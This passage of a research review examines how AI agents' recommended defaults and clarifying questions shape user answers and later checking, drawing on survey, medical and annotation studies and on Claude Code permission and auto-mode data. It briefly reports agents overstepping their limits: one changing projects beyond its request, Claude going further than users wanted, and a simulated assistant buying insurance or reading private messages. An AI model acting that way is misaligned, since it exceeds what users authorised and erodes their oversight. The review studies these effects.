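Asking "Has this changed?" roughly doubled the first reports of change when an interviewer was present, but made almost no difference online. Al Baghal thinks people were probably agreeing with the interviewer. Jäckle and Eckman suggest that some interviewers, used to the other wording, may have entered "yes" to mean that nothing had changed. By either explanation, the problem should be smaller on an agent's form, because there is no interviewer to agree with or to enter the wrong answer, though a chatty agent might bring back some of the social pressure.

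The follow-up question corrected 264 of 807 reported changes, or about a third. But it couldn't catch changes that people had failed to report, because those who said that nothing had changed didn't have to give their answer again. Agents' forms have the same weakness, since someone who rejects a proposed total of $46.20 has to choose or type another, but someone who wrongly accepts it gets no further question.

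### When the questioner makes up the answer

In normal dependent interviewing, the proposed answer is one the person gave in an earlier interview, so they can compare it with their own memory and may even remember saying it. An agent proposes its own guess, so a shop owner who sees $46.20 may have no memory of that figure to compare it with. The guess is also less likely to be right than last year's answer about a job, because the agent asks mostly when it is unsure. The low error rates in panel surveys therefore probably make agents' defaults look safer than they are.

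Cognitive interviews are a closer comparison to an agent asking for clarification. Researchers use them to test a draft questionnaire by asking people to answer each question and explain how they understood it. Much like an agent that wants to know what an instruction meant, the interviewer can either ask openly or propose an interpretation.

In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared asking people to confirm an interpretation with asking them an open question, using 67 interviews about a health questionnaire. One draft question asked how important it was to judge people by their own actions rather than their families'. Some interviewers followed up with "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" Others asked, "who were you picturing doing the judging?" The researchers wrote a pair of follow-ups like this for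 each of 45 questions, deliberately choosing interpretations that few people would think of themselves.

| Reply | Interviewer proposed an interpretation | Interviewer asked openly |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it along with another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Just said no | 41.6% | Not applicable |

When the interviewer proposed the unlikely interpretation, people agreed 45% of the time that they had used it, at least in part. They mentioned it themselves only 23% of the time. If 23% is how often people really understood the question that way, roughly three in ten of those who hadn't agreed that they had. This is lower than the 64% in the German accident, but the proposed interpretations were meant to be implausible, and an agent's wrong guesses should be harder to spot. The estimate is also less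 certain because there is no record of what people were thinking.

Proposing an interpretation also made people less likely to describe a different one. They did so three-quarters of the time when interviewers asked openly, but only 13% of the time when the interviewer had proposed an interpretation. Part of the reason is that "no" is a complete answer to a yes/no question, even though it leaves the interviewer without the information they wanted. Similarly, if an agent asks "Is $46.20 right?", the answer "no" doesn't reveal whether the total is $42 or $44.10.

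Among people who heard a proposed interpretation, those without a bachelor's degree agreed 53% of the time, compared with 31% for those with one. When interviewers asked openly, the two groups mentioned the interpretation about equally often. This fits with satisficing, unlike the results from the two German surveys. One possible explanation is that describing how you understood a question takes mental effort, so simply agreeing saves more work. But the sample was small, and the researchers didn't record which interviewer talked to whom, so differences between interviewers may have affected the results.

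Conrad and colleagues advise against proposing interpretations without evidence, except to check something the person has already said or implied. An agent can use the same distinction. If the shop owner wrote last week that every order now includes a ten percent charge, an agent that asks "So the total should be $46.20?" is checking whether it understood, and the evidence from dependent interviewing applies fairly well. If the agent has only noticed that $46.20 is ten percent more than $42, it is proposing an explanation that may never have occurred to the owner.

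Surveys, like donation forms, also differ from an AI agent's clarifying questions in stakes and expertise. A respondent who misremembers when a benefit stopped loses nothing, and interviewers don't claim to know more about respondents' lives than the respondents do.

Survey researchers could now study this directly. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) describes a web survey in which 1,800 people talked to chatbots that asked them to elaborate and sorted their answers into categories during the conversation. In a similar survey, the chatbot could propose a category to some people and ask others to choose from a list with no suggestion. If the questions were about facts in official records, the researchers could measure how often people accept a chatbot's wrong guess about their own lives.

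## When the suggestion comes from a machine

Until someone runs such a survey, the closest evidence on how people treat a machine's guesses comes from experiments in which people check an AI's suggestions as part of a task. For example, a doctor might see a proposed diagnosis, or an online worker might decide whether a program read a table correctly. In most of these experiments, the researchers know the right answers, so they can count the wrong suggestions that people accept.

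### How researchers measure the pull

Anchoring and automation bias could both lead someone to accept $46.20, but researchers measure them differently.

For anchoring, they measure how far an answer moves. Suppose an agent asks a shop owner how many orders a day the website should be able to handle. The owner has 200 in mind, the agent proposes 400, and the owner answers 300. The weight of advice compares this movement with the distance to the suggestion:

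weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (suggestion − first answer)

In this example it is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the owner ignored the suggestion and 1 if they adopted it.

A high weight isn't always a mistake. If the agent's estimate is about as good as the owner's and neither influenced the other, averaging the two is sensible because their errors partly cancel out. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. The weight measures how much the advice influenced someone, so judging whether it misled them also requires knowing the right answer.

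Researchers measure automation bias by counting how often people answer correctly on their own, then switch to a wrong answer after a machine suggests it. This works for choices like $42 or $46.20, where nobody would pick a number in between.

These measurements require the person's answer from before they saw the suggestion. Coding agents don't collect that answer because they present the recommendation with the question, so their ordinary logs can't show how much the recommendations change people's answers.

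### Pathologists before and after advice

Rosbach and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment. They asked 28 specialists, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

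On average, the AI helped. Without a time limit, the specialists' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the time limit, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2.

To count new errors, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7%, a specialist who had been on the correct side of the threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI's advice moved a specialist from the wrong side to the correct one. More of these switches were harmful than helpful, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. This can happen because an estimate can get closer to the truth and still cross the threshold. If the true figure is 24%, for example, an estimate of 26% is much closer than one of 5%, but it is on the wrong side.

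A designer shouldn't use 7% as *f*, the rate of false acceptance in the earlier calculation, because *f* covers only cases in which the suggestion is wrong. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. If, for example, the specialists had been right on their own in 120 of the cases where the AI was wrong, the 38 harmful switches would be 32% of the cases in which it could have misled them. Rosbach and colleagues note that studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%, but if those studies counted the same way, their rates also understate false acceptance.

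In their final estimates, the specialists gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. The specialists could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group estimated the images twice without the AI. Someone whose first guess was much too low would probably guess higher the second time anyway. A roughly accurate AI would also have given a higher figure, so that change would look like the AI's influence. Some of the 38 harmful switches may also be ordinary changes of mind.

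The time limit didn't make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition. The estimates after these switches were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but this difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases.

More experienced specialists relied less on the AI. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, the researchers estimated that someone with over 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than someone with under five. Specialists who were more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less, though this result was borderline. Those who were more confident with the AI on the screen relied on it more. Following the AI may have made them confident, since it is reassuring to see a machine's figure close to your own. So a shop owner's confidence in $46.20 after accepting it is weak evidence that they checked it.

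A study of mammograms shows how large the effect can be when the suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. This table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

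| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some radiologists would have made mistakes without any suggestion, so the false acceptance rate was probably somewhat lower than the inexperienced group's 80% error rate. If it were 80%, a default would almost never be the best choice in the earlier calculation. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product, so the results show how people respond to a machine they have reason to trust, not how well any real product works.

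### When disagreeing takes more work

An experiment with ordinary online workers used wording closer to that of a clarifying question. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies ideas from survey research to AI suggestions, and Eckman also co-wrote *Is that still the same?* The researchers recruited 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The form gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked, "Is this correct?" The table was on the same screen, so people could check the figure themselves.

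Each participant checked ten figures suggested by an AI. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the rest could just mark it as incorrect. The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would get a bonus. They scored participants only on the last seven suggestions, four of which were wrong.

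People who had to enter a correction accepted more suggestions, both correct and wrong. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to enter anything, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept any suggestion without making them less accurate overall.

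How extra work affects accuracy depends on how often the suggestions are right. Suppose it makes people accept wrong suggestions 3 percentage points more often and reject correct ones 4 percentage points less often. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the two changes cancel out. If 90% are right, accuracy rises by about 3.3 percentage points, because there are far more correct suggestions to reject by mistake. So making a default easier to reject could lead to more wrong answers, particularly if users are suspicious of an agent that is usually right.

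About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more of the AI's mistakes and were less accurate overall, though the sceptics rejected more correct figures. The participants who hadn't answered these questions performed much like those with favourable views. People who choose to work with a coding agent presumably like AI more than average, so they may accept more wrong defaults than a random sample would.

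Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. The result for accuracy is a little surprising, because three mistakes in a row seem a good reason to be careful with the fourth suggestion. Three examples may be too few to change people's minds about a machine, or the participants may have judged each figure separately, as they were supposed to.

How often people caught a mistake depended heavily on its type. They noticed 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke a rule in the instructions. If an agent is right 90% of the time and people accept 18% of its wrong defaults, a default is the best choice when a mistake wastes between about 1.5 and 21 minutes. If they accept 69%, that range shrinks to about three to six minutes. These figures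 come from very few tables, but they suggest that a default is much safer when the person can see what is wrong with it. A shop owner would probably catch a total with two digits swapped, but might well miss one that applies the service charge to an exempt order.

People spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure, whether they judged it correctly or not, and took no longer over wrong suggestions than over right ones. A company therefore can't count on response times to identify the recommendations that users accepted by mistake. These participants also spent most of a minute on each figure, while the earlier calculation assumes that a user accepts a default in five seconds.

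### Speed and shared mistakes

People who prepare data for training AI often correct a program's suggested labels instead of starting from scratch, a practice called pre-annotation. This is meant to save time, and sometimes it does. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) had four people mark the grammatical structure of Czech sentences by linking every word to the word it depends on and labelling the relationship. Each person did some texts from scratch and corrected a program's analysis of others.

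On average, people took almost 1.7 times as long working from scratch as they did starting from the program's analysis. Without other aids, they got 94.5% of links and labels right from scratch and 95.0% with the program's analysis, a difference well within the margin of error. The program alone had scored about 91% on similar text. People presumably left some of its mistakes in place, but those who started from scratch made about as many of their own.

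The annotators also agreed with each other more when they started from the program's analysis. Agreement doesn't always mean they were right, because people who see the same wrong suggestion can make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which mistakes after pre-annotation followed a pattern, while people's own mistakes were more random. A second person can catch random mistakes more easily. If a second developer sees the same "$46.20 (Recommended)", their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right than it seems.

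Suggestions don't always save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to choose labels for quotes from community discussions, such as reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Workers without suggestions took 54 seconds per quote in the main experiment. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds, although they spent part of that time answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

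These results probably differ because accepting a suggestion saves different kinds of work. Marking a sentence from scratch takes many actions, so a mostly correct draft saves a lot of them. Choosing labels takes only a few clicks, and most of the effort goes into reading and deciding. Answering a clarifying question with two to four options is more like choosing labels. A default can save much time only if the person spends less time thinking, which also makes them more likely to accept a wrong one. The saving should be more dependable when the agent fills in a long configuration file and asks the person to correct it.

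### Good advice that people ignore

People also reject good suggestions from machines, though the main worry so far has been that they trust machines too much. Rosbach and colleagues thought their specialists seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the advice was right. In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of people accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

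*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. The doctors presumably ignored some good advice or didn't ask for it in a useful way. The paper also mentions a later trial that found a modest improvement.

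People who do use the advice can gain a lot. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds), while incorrect advice made people less accurate than they were without advice. A suggestion can also remind people of something they overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what sentences reveal about their speakers, found that human annotators were usually right about the labels they applied but often missed about half of those that fitted. The model's labels included some that the annotators had missed, such as one for an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

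People who have the most to gain from suggestions may also be the easiest to mislead. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased. Someone building their first website may be in the same position as the less experienced doctors.

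A default can therefore improve answers on average and still cause mistakes that people wouldn't otherwise make. Suppose people answer a difficult neutral question correctly 70% of the time. With a default, they answer correctly 95% of the time when the default is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The default then raises average accuracy if the agent is right more than about 55% of the time. In the earlier example, the agent asks mostly when it is unsure and its defaults are right 66% of the time, which would raise accuracy to about 76%.

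Total mistakes fall from 30 to 24 in every 100 answers, but about 20 of the 24 now occur when the agent's recommendation is wrong. The change is worthwhile if the agent is wrong mainly about small things, like the name of a file. If it tends to be wrong about prices, the shop might prefer the 30 scattered mistakes.

### When the person is still making up their mind

All of this assumes there is a right answer. When a question is about a preference that may still be forming, researchers can only compare the answers of people who saw different suggestions.

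The labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is a step in this direction, because reasonable people can disagree about what a quote is about. Five workers labelled each quote. Without suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the form presented them. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them and on 38% when the form had already highlighted them.

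The workers didn't seem careless. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, and they felt more confident with them. But the suggestions changed what a reader would conclude from the data. One label was for people who based their vaccine decisions on data. The majority applied it to 4 quotes without suggestions and to 19 with them. GPT-4 also looked much more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, although its labels hadn't changed.

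These workers were interpreting what other people had said, though, not saying what they wanted themselves. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested people's own opinions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to argue one side. Afterwards, all the writers answered a survey about social media, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant influenced both the posts and the opinions the writers gave in the survey.

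The survey is better evidence than the posts that the writers' opinions shifted. Someone might leave a suggested sentence in a post because it saves typing, just as they might accept a recommended test style to get on with their work. But the survey asked the writers what they thought, without suggesting any text. The researchers also chose which side the assistant took, so the shift can't have come from the assistant knowing what each person really believed. Some writers may have found the assistant's arguments convincing, which isn't a mistake.

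*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen. It found that people who write with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ideas it offers. A default answer could have a similar effect. If an agent asks a shop owner an open question about how the tests should work, the owner might remember that a nephew will maintain them and needs something simple. If the agent offers "Calculate the total from the tax rate (Recommended)", the owner may only consider whether that sounds reasonable, and never think of the nephew.

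These results probably don't apply directly to a coding agent. The effect could be weaker, because a clarifying question may contain only one label and a line of description, while a writing assistant can keep suggesting arguments as someone composes a post. It could also be stronger, because many people have no opinion about how to write a test, while most already have some opinion about social media.

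A researcher could check this by giving people two equally good ways to write their tests and choosing at random which one the agent recommends. A month later, she could offer the same people the same choice for a new project, with no recommendation. If they still favoured the option the agent had recommended, the recommendation had influenced them beyond saving them a decision, though some of them might just have got used to that option.

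## How answering a question changes later checking

A person who wrongly accepts $46.20 gets another chance to notice the mistake when they read the finished work. But answering the agent's questions may make them read that work less carefully.

*Is That Clear?*, published in November 2026, tests this most directly. The researchers gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or planning a night in New York. A brief listed three requirements for each decision, and an AI assistant then proposed a plan of about 200 words. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before proposing the plan.

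In the smart lock scenario, for example, the brief required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person would rather fit the lock themselves, and deal with any problems, or pay for someone to visit. If they chose to fit it themselves, the plan included that. But in the flawed version of the plan, a bracket they needed would take two weeks to arrive, so the plan missed the deadline even though it followed their answer.

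Each person saw one correct plan and two flawed plans that each broke one requirement. The brief appeared beside the plan, so people could find the mistake by comparing the two. The researchers chose this kind of mistake after a pilot in which six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a plan that misreported its sources.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
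| Mean time reviewing a plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Mean time judging it and requesting changes | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Flawed plans where the person named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the other differences are clearer. People who had answered questions also reviewed the correct plans faster, so the time difference doesn't come only from the other group stopping to examine mistakes.

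The questions don't seem to have made people worse at telling good plans from bad ones. In both groups, people accepted correct plans 22 to 24 percentage points more often than flawed ones. The questions did make people more likely to accept any plan, partly because the plans already reflected what they had chosen. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of plans to 11%. But matching people's preferences doesn't justify accepting a plan with an error, such as a lock that arrives too late.

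Whether less checking is worthwhile depends on how often plans are flawed and how much harm a flaw does. People who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each plan, not counting the time they took to answer. If one plan in five is flawed, accepting an extra 13% of the flawed plans means 2.6 more mistakes per 100 plans. The time saved then outweighs the harm only if each one wastes less than about half an hour. If one plan in twenty is flawed, the limit is about two hours.

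The extra mistakes were mostly in topics the questions had covered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a plan with a flaw in one of those topics, and 43% accepted a plan with a flaw in the topic the assistant hadn't asked about, close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions. People also named the flaw less often when a question had covered its topic, 23% of the time compared with 37%.

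This is awkward because agents should ask about the choices that matter most. Suppose the agent asks whether the test should contain a fixed total or calculate it from the tax rate. The shop owner chooses the calculation, and the agent writes the test using last year's rate. The owner sees that the agent did what they asked and may not check the rate.

People who only vaguely suspect a mistake seem to rarely object to it. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether people had noticed it. People who said they had noticed it had kept the flawed paragraph 24% of the time, but those who said they had only suspected a problem had kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing. People may not have remembered their suspicions accurately after hearing the answer.

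### A feeling of having been understood

The researchers think that answering a question can make people feel that the assistant has understood them. In ordinary conversation, people ask and answer questions until they think they understand each other well enough to continue, a process psychologists call grounding. When an assistant asks about fitting a lock and then visibly uses the answer, the person may think the whole topic is settled, including a deadline that neither of them mentioned.

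People's ratings fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, those who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their requirements and preferences at 5.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They were also more satisfied (5.3 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7). General trust did not clearly differ between the groups. A company that surveyed its users about trust could therefore miss the change in checking, and one that trained its agent on satisfaction would be rewarding that change.

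*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found a similar feeling among people asking their own questions. In its largest study, 130 people discussed a health concern with an assistant that asked clarifying questions and with an ordinary one. They rated the one that asked questions higher for understanding their goals and tailoring its replies. But it also used a different screen layout, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. The study didn't test whether people noticed errors.

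Another explanation for the results with planted mistakes is that the answers made the plans more personal. Paragraphs on topics covered by questions matched what people had chosen, while the assistant picked the remaining preference at random. People may read a paragraph more critically when it doesn't suit them. They may also read faster about a topic they have just considered, although that wouldn't explain why they felt less need to double-check.

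The experiment can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test them by surveying people about their preferences a week earlier, then using the answers in the plans without the assistant asking anything. If people checked those plans just as little, the cause would be the personal fit, not the conversation. The distinction matters less for someone using a real agent, because a useful agent both asks and acts on the answer.

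The setting may matter more. Participants didn't have to use the lock they chose, and people might check a plan for their own front door more carefully. On the other hand, the researchers told participants to compare the plans with the requirements, an instruction that real agents seldom give. In addition, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI.

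### If the assistant had recommended an answer

The questions in this experiment had neutral options, each with a benefit and a drawback. The results therefore show an effect of asking a question, not of recommending an answer.

A default could reduce checking further. Someone who accepts "Fit it yourself (Recommended)" with a keystroke has thought less about installation than someone who weighed both options, and so has less to compare the plan with. The assistant may also seem to understand the user especially well if it guesses their preference before they state it.

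But a default could make people more careful. They might see the choice as the assistant's and check it as they would any other suggestion. A bad default might also show them that the assistant has misunderstood, which neutral options can't do.

To find out, researchers could add a third group that gets the same questions with one option marked at random. They could also mark an option that breaks a requirement, such as an installer with no free appointments for two weeks, and see whether people catch the mistake when they answer, when they read the plan, or not at all.

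The earlier calculation assumed that nobody catches a wrong default after accepting it. Suppose instead that 40% of people accept a wrong default, and that 60% of those people also accept the resulting plan. The 60% is the rate at which people accepted flaws in topics that a question had covered. Under these assumptions, 24% of wrong defaults would get past both checks. The true share could be higher than 24%, because people who believe the default have little reason to question a plan that agrees with it.

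### The fiftieth permission prompt

Participants in *Is That Clear?* answered at most six questions, while someone who works with an agent all day may answer many more. There is little evidence on how people's answers to clarifying questions change over a day, but there is some on permission prompts, which ask whether an agent may run a command or change a file.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. At the time, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These high approval rates alone don't show that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

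The August post reports a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support auto mode, in which a model reviews most actions instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, so the comparison may overstate the effect of repetition. Commenting on the post, Willison (2026) accepts that this kind of fatigue is real but wants more independent confirmation of the post's other security claims.

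Software practitioners describe the same habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 of them and a survey of another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The true figures may well be higher, since people don't always notice or admit such habits. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

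Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, and the same warning applies to an agent that learns its defaults from past replies. If the shop owner has accepted a calculated test ten times, they may like calculated tests or may have stopped reading the question. An agent that treats those replies as proof of a preference will recommend the same option with more confidence next time.

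### Choosing to be asked

People who want more control can tell an agent to ask them first, but this may protect them less than they expect, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

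One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 decided only on actions a model had flagged, including all seven that went too far. The remaining 35 set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could let the assistant act, have it ask first, or forbid the action.

People who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 133 of 199, or 66.8%. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the same seven actions, and those who saw only flagged actions approved 46.1%. The gap was wider for private messages. Of the 23 people whose own rule made the assistant ask, 17 let it read them, compared with 12 of the 34 who decided on every action.

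This comparison is not entirely fair. People who had forbidden a category didn't see its prompts, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. But that can't explain the whole gap, because even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, about 60% of the actions beyond the request went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan also recruited some of the people with rules later, without random assignment, but found a similar result after excluding them.

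The study can't show why people with rules approved more. Setting a rule, like answering a clarifying question, may have made them feel they had already dealt with the matter. They reported feeling in control, and Yan found no reliable difference between them and the other groups in this feeling, even though more unrequested actions went through.

Approving an action outside the request isn't always a mistake, since a traveller may be glad the assistant suggested insurance. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an action similar to one the person had said it should never take, and people approved 24 of them. They may have had a good reason in the particular case, or they may have found it easier to agree. They gave these approvals even though the prompts didn't recommend it.

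Yan concludes that "Ask is not a neutral compromise" between allowing and forbidding an action, because asking only postpones the decision. Similarly, telling a coding agent to ask about every assumption protects users only if they think about their answers. If each question comes with a default and they keep pressing Enter, they accept the agent's assumptions anyway but feel that they chose them.

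### Permission to act and what the person meant

Permission prompts and clarifying questions can look alike on screen. In Anthropic's developer tools, both pause the agent and reach the application through the same function. But an agent uses a permission prompt to ask whether it may do something, and a clarifying question to find out what the person wants.

If the agent asks to edit the order test and the shop owner agrees, the owner hasn't confirmed that $46.20 is right. And if they choose $46.20 for the test, they haven't allowed the agent to change prices on the website. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent used that access to change other projects too.

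Software can also misjudge what a user has agreed to. In tests of auto mode, the reviewing model missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same error could occur if an agent treated an accepted default as a deliberate instruction and later relied on it to correct old invoices.

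Approval fatigue probably affects clarifying questions less when the options are neutral. "Yes" is nearly always a safe answer to a permission prompt, so people can learn to click it without reading. A neutral list has no answer that is right every time, but putting a recommended option at the top gives people one that usually works, which makes the question more like a permission prompt. The testers approved the dangerous command about 86% of the time. If people accepted wrong defaults that often, a default would never be the best choice in the earlier calculation.

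There is reason to expect a lower rate. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Like a clarifying question, a plan concerns what the person wants, which people may find easier to judge than a command. However, they may reject a plan because they want to add an idea of their own, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they would catch a wrong assumption.

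Clarifying questions should also be less frequent than permission prompts, but they are becoming an important part of how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

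| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude's most common reason for stopping is also the one that best suits a recommendation, but the study doesn't report how often Claude recommended an approach or how often people followed the recommendation. Claude itself classified the stops. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions.

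The study suggests that experienced users change how they supervise an agent rather than stop supervising it. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who supervises this way might catch a wrong default after accepting it, if the tool shows what it assumed.

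Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, so many users now see far fewer permission prompts. Users may give a clarifying question more attention when little else stops the agent. They also need to, because the agent may build the rest of its work on their answer.

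## When nobody answers the question

An agent can ask a good question and get no reply. Suppose the shop owner starts a long job at six in the evening and goes home, and ten minutes later the agent asks whether the order total is $42 or $46.20. If the agent has a default answer, it can use that and carry on, but the default then becomes the decision even though nobody has read it.

In the earlier calculation, people noticed some of the wrong defaults and stopped them, but they can't do that when they're away from the screen. If people accept 40% of wrong defaults when they reply, and 30% of defaults take effect without a reply, 58% of the wrong ones get through.

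### Four policies for silence

| Policy | What happens to the failing test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Nothing changes until the owner replies | The rest of the job may stop too |
| Continue on the agent's own judgement | The agent picks an answer, perhaps one it never offered | The owner can't predict the result |
| Take the recommended option and record it | The agent changes the test to $46.20 and lists this as an assumption | A wrong guess stays until somebody reads the list |
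| Take the most cautious option | The agent leaves the code and test alone and marks the test as unresolved | The job comes back incomplete |

According to Anthropic, a program waiting for an answer can save the session, exit and resume when the answer arrives. The computer doesn't have to run all night, but the work still stops until someone answers.

The second and third policies often give the same result, since the recommendation usually matches the agent's guess. The third is more predictable, because someone who glanced at the question before leaving knows what the agent will do.

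The most cautious option can be hard to identify. For unattended Codex runs, *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests telling the agent to apply "the most conservative interpretation" and leave a note in the code. Changing the code back to $42 looks conservative because it keeps the old price, but if the shop has introduced a charge, that edit removes it. For some choices, such as how to write a test, neither option is more cautious.

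### Claude Code's 60-second timer

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that Claude would save multiple-choice questions for decisions "it genuinely cannot make itself". Five weeks later, the company added a timer that let Claude go ahead if nobody answered those questions.

Claude Code 2.1.198, released on 1 July, added a timer that let Claude continue if nobody answered a question within 60 seconds. Anthropic left the change out of its changelog, but Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) lists new settings in the package for "AFK" (away from keyboard) countdowns and timeouts.

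Some details come from nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the developer Olaf Alders. The countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If someone had answered only some of the questions in a set, the timer submitted those answers and Claude guessed the rest. The timer didn't apply to permission prompts, so the article's title is misleading. But for users who had turned those prompts off, a question might be the only point at which Claude stopped.

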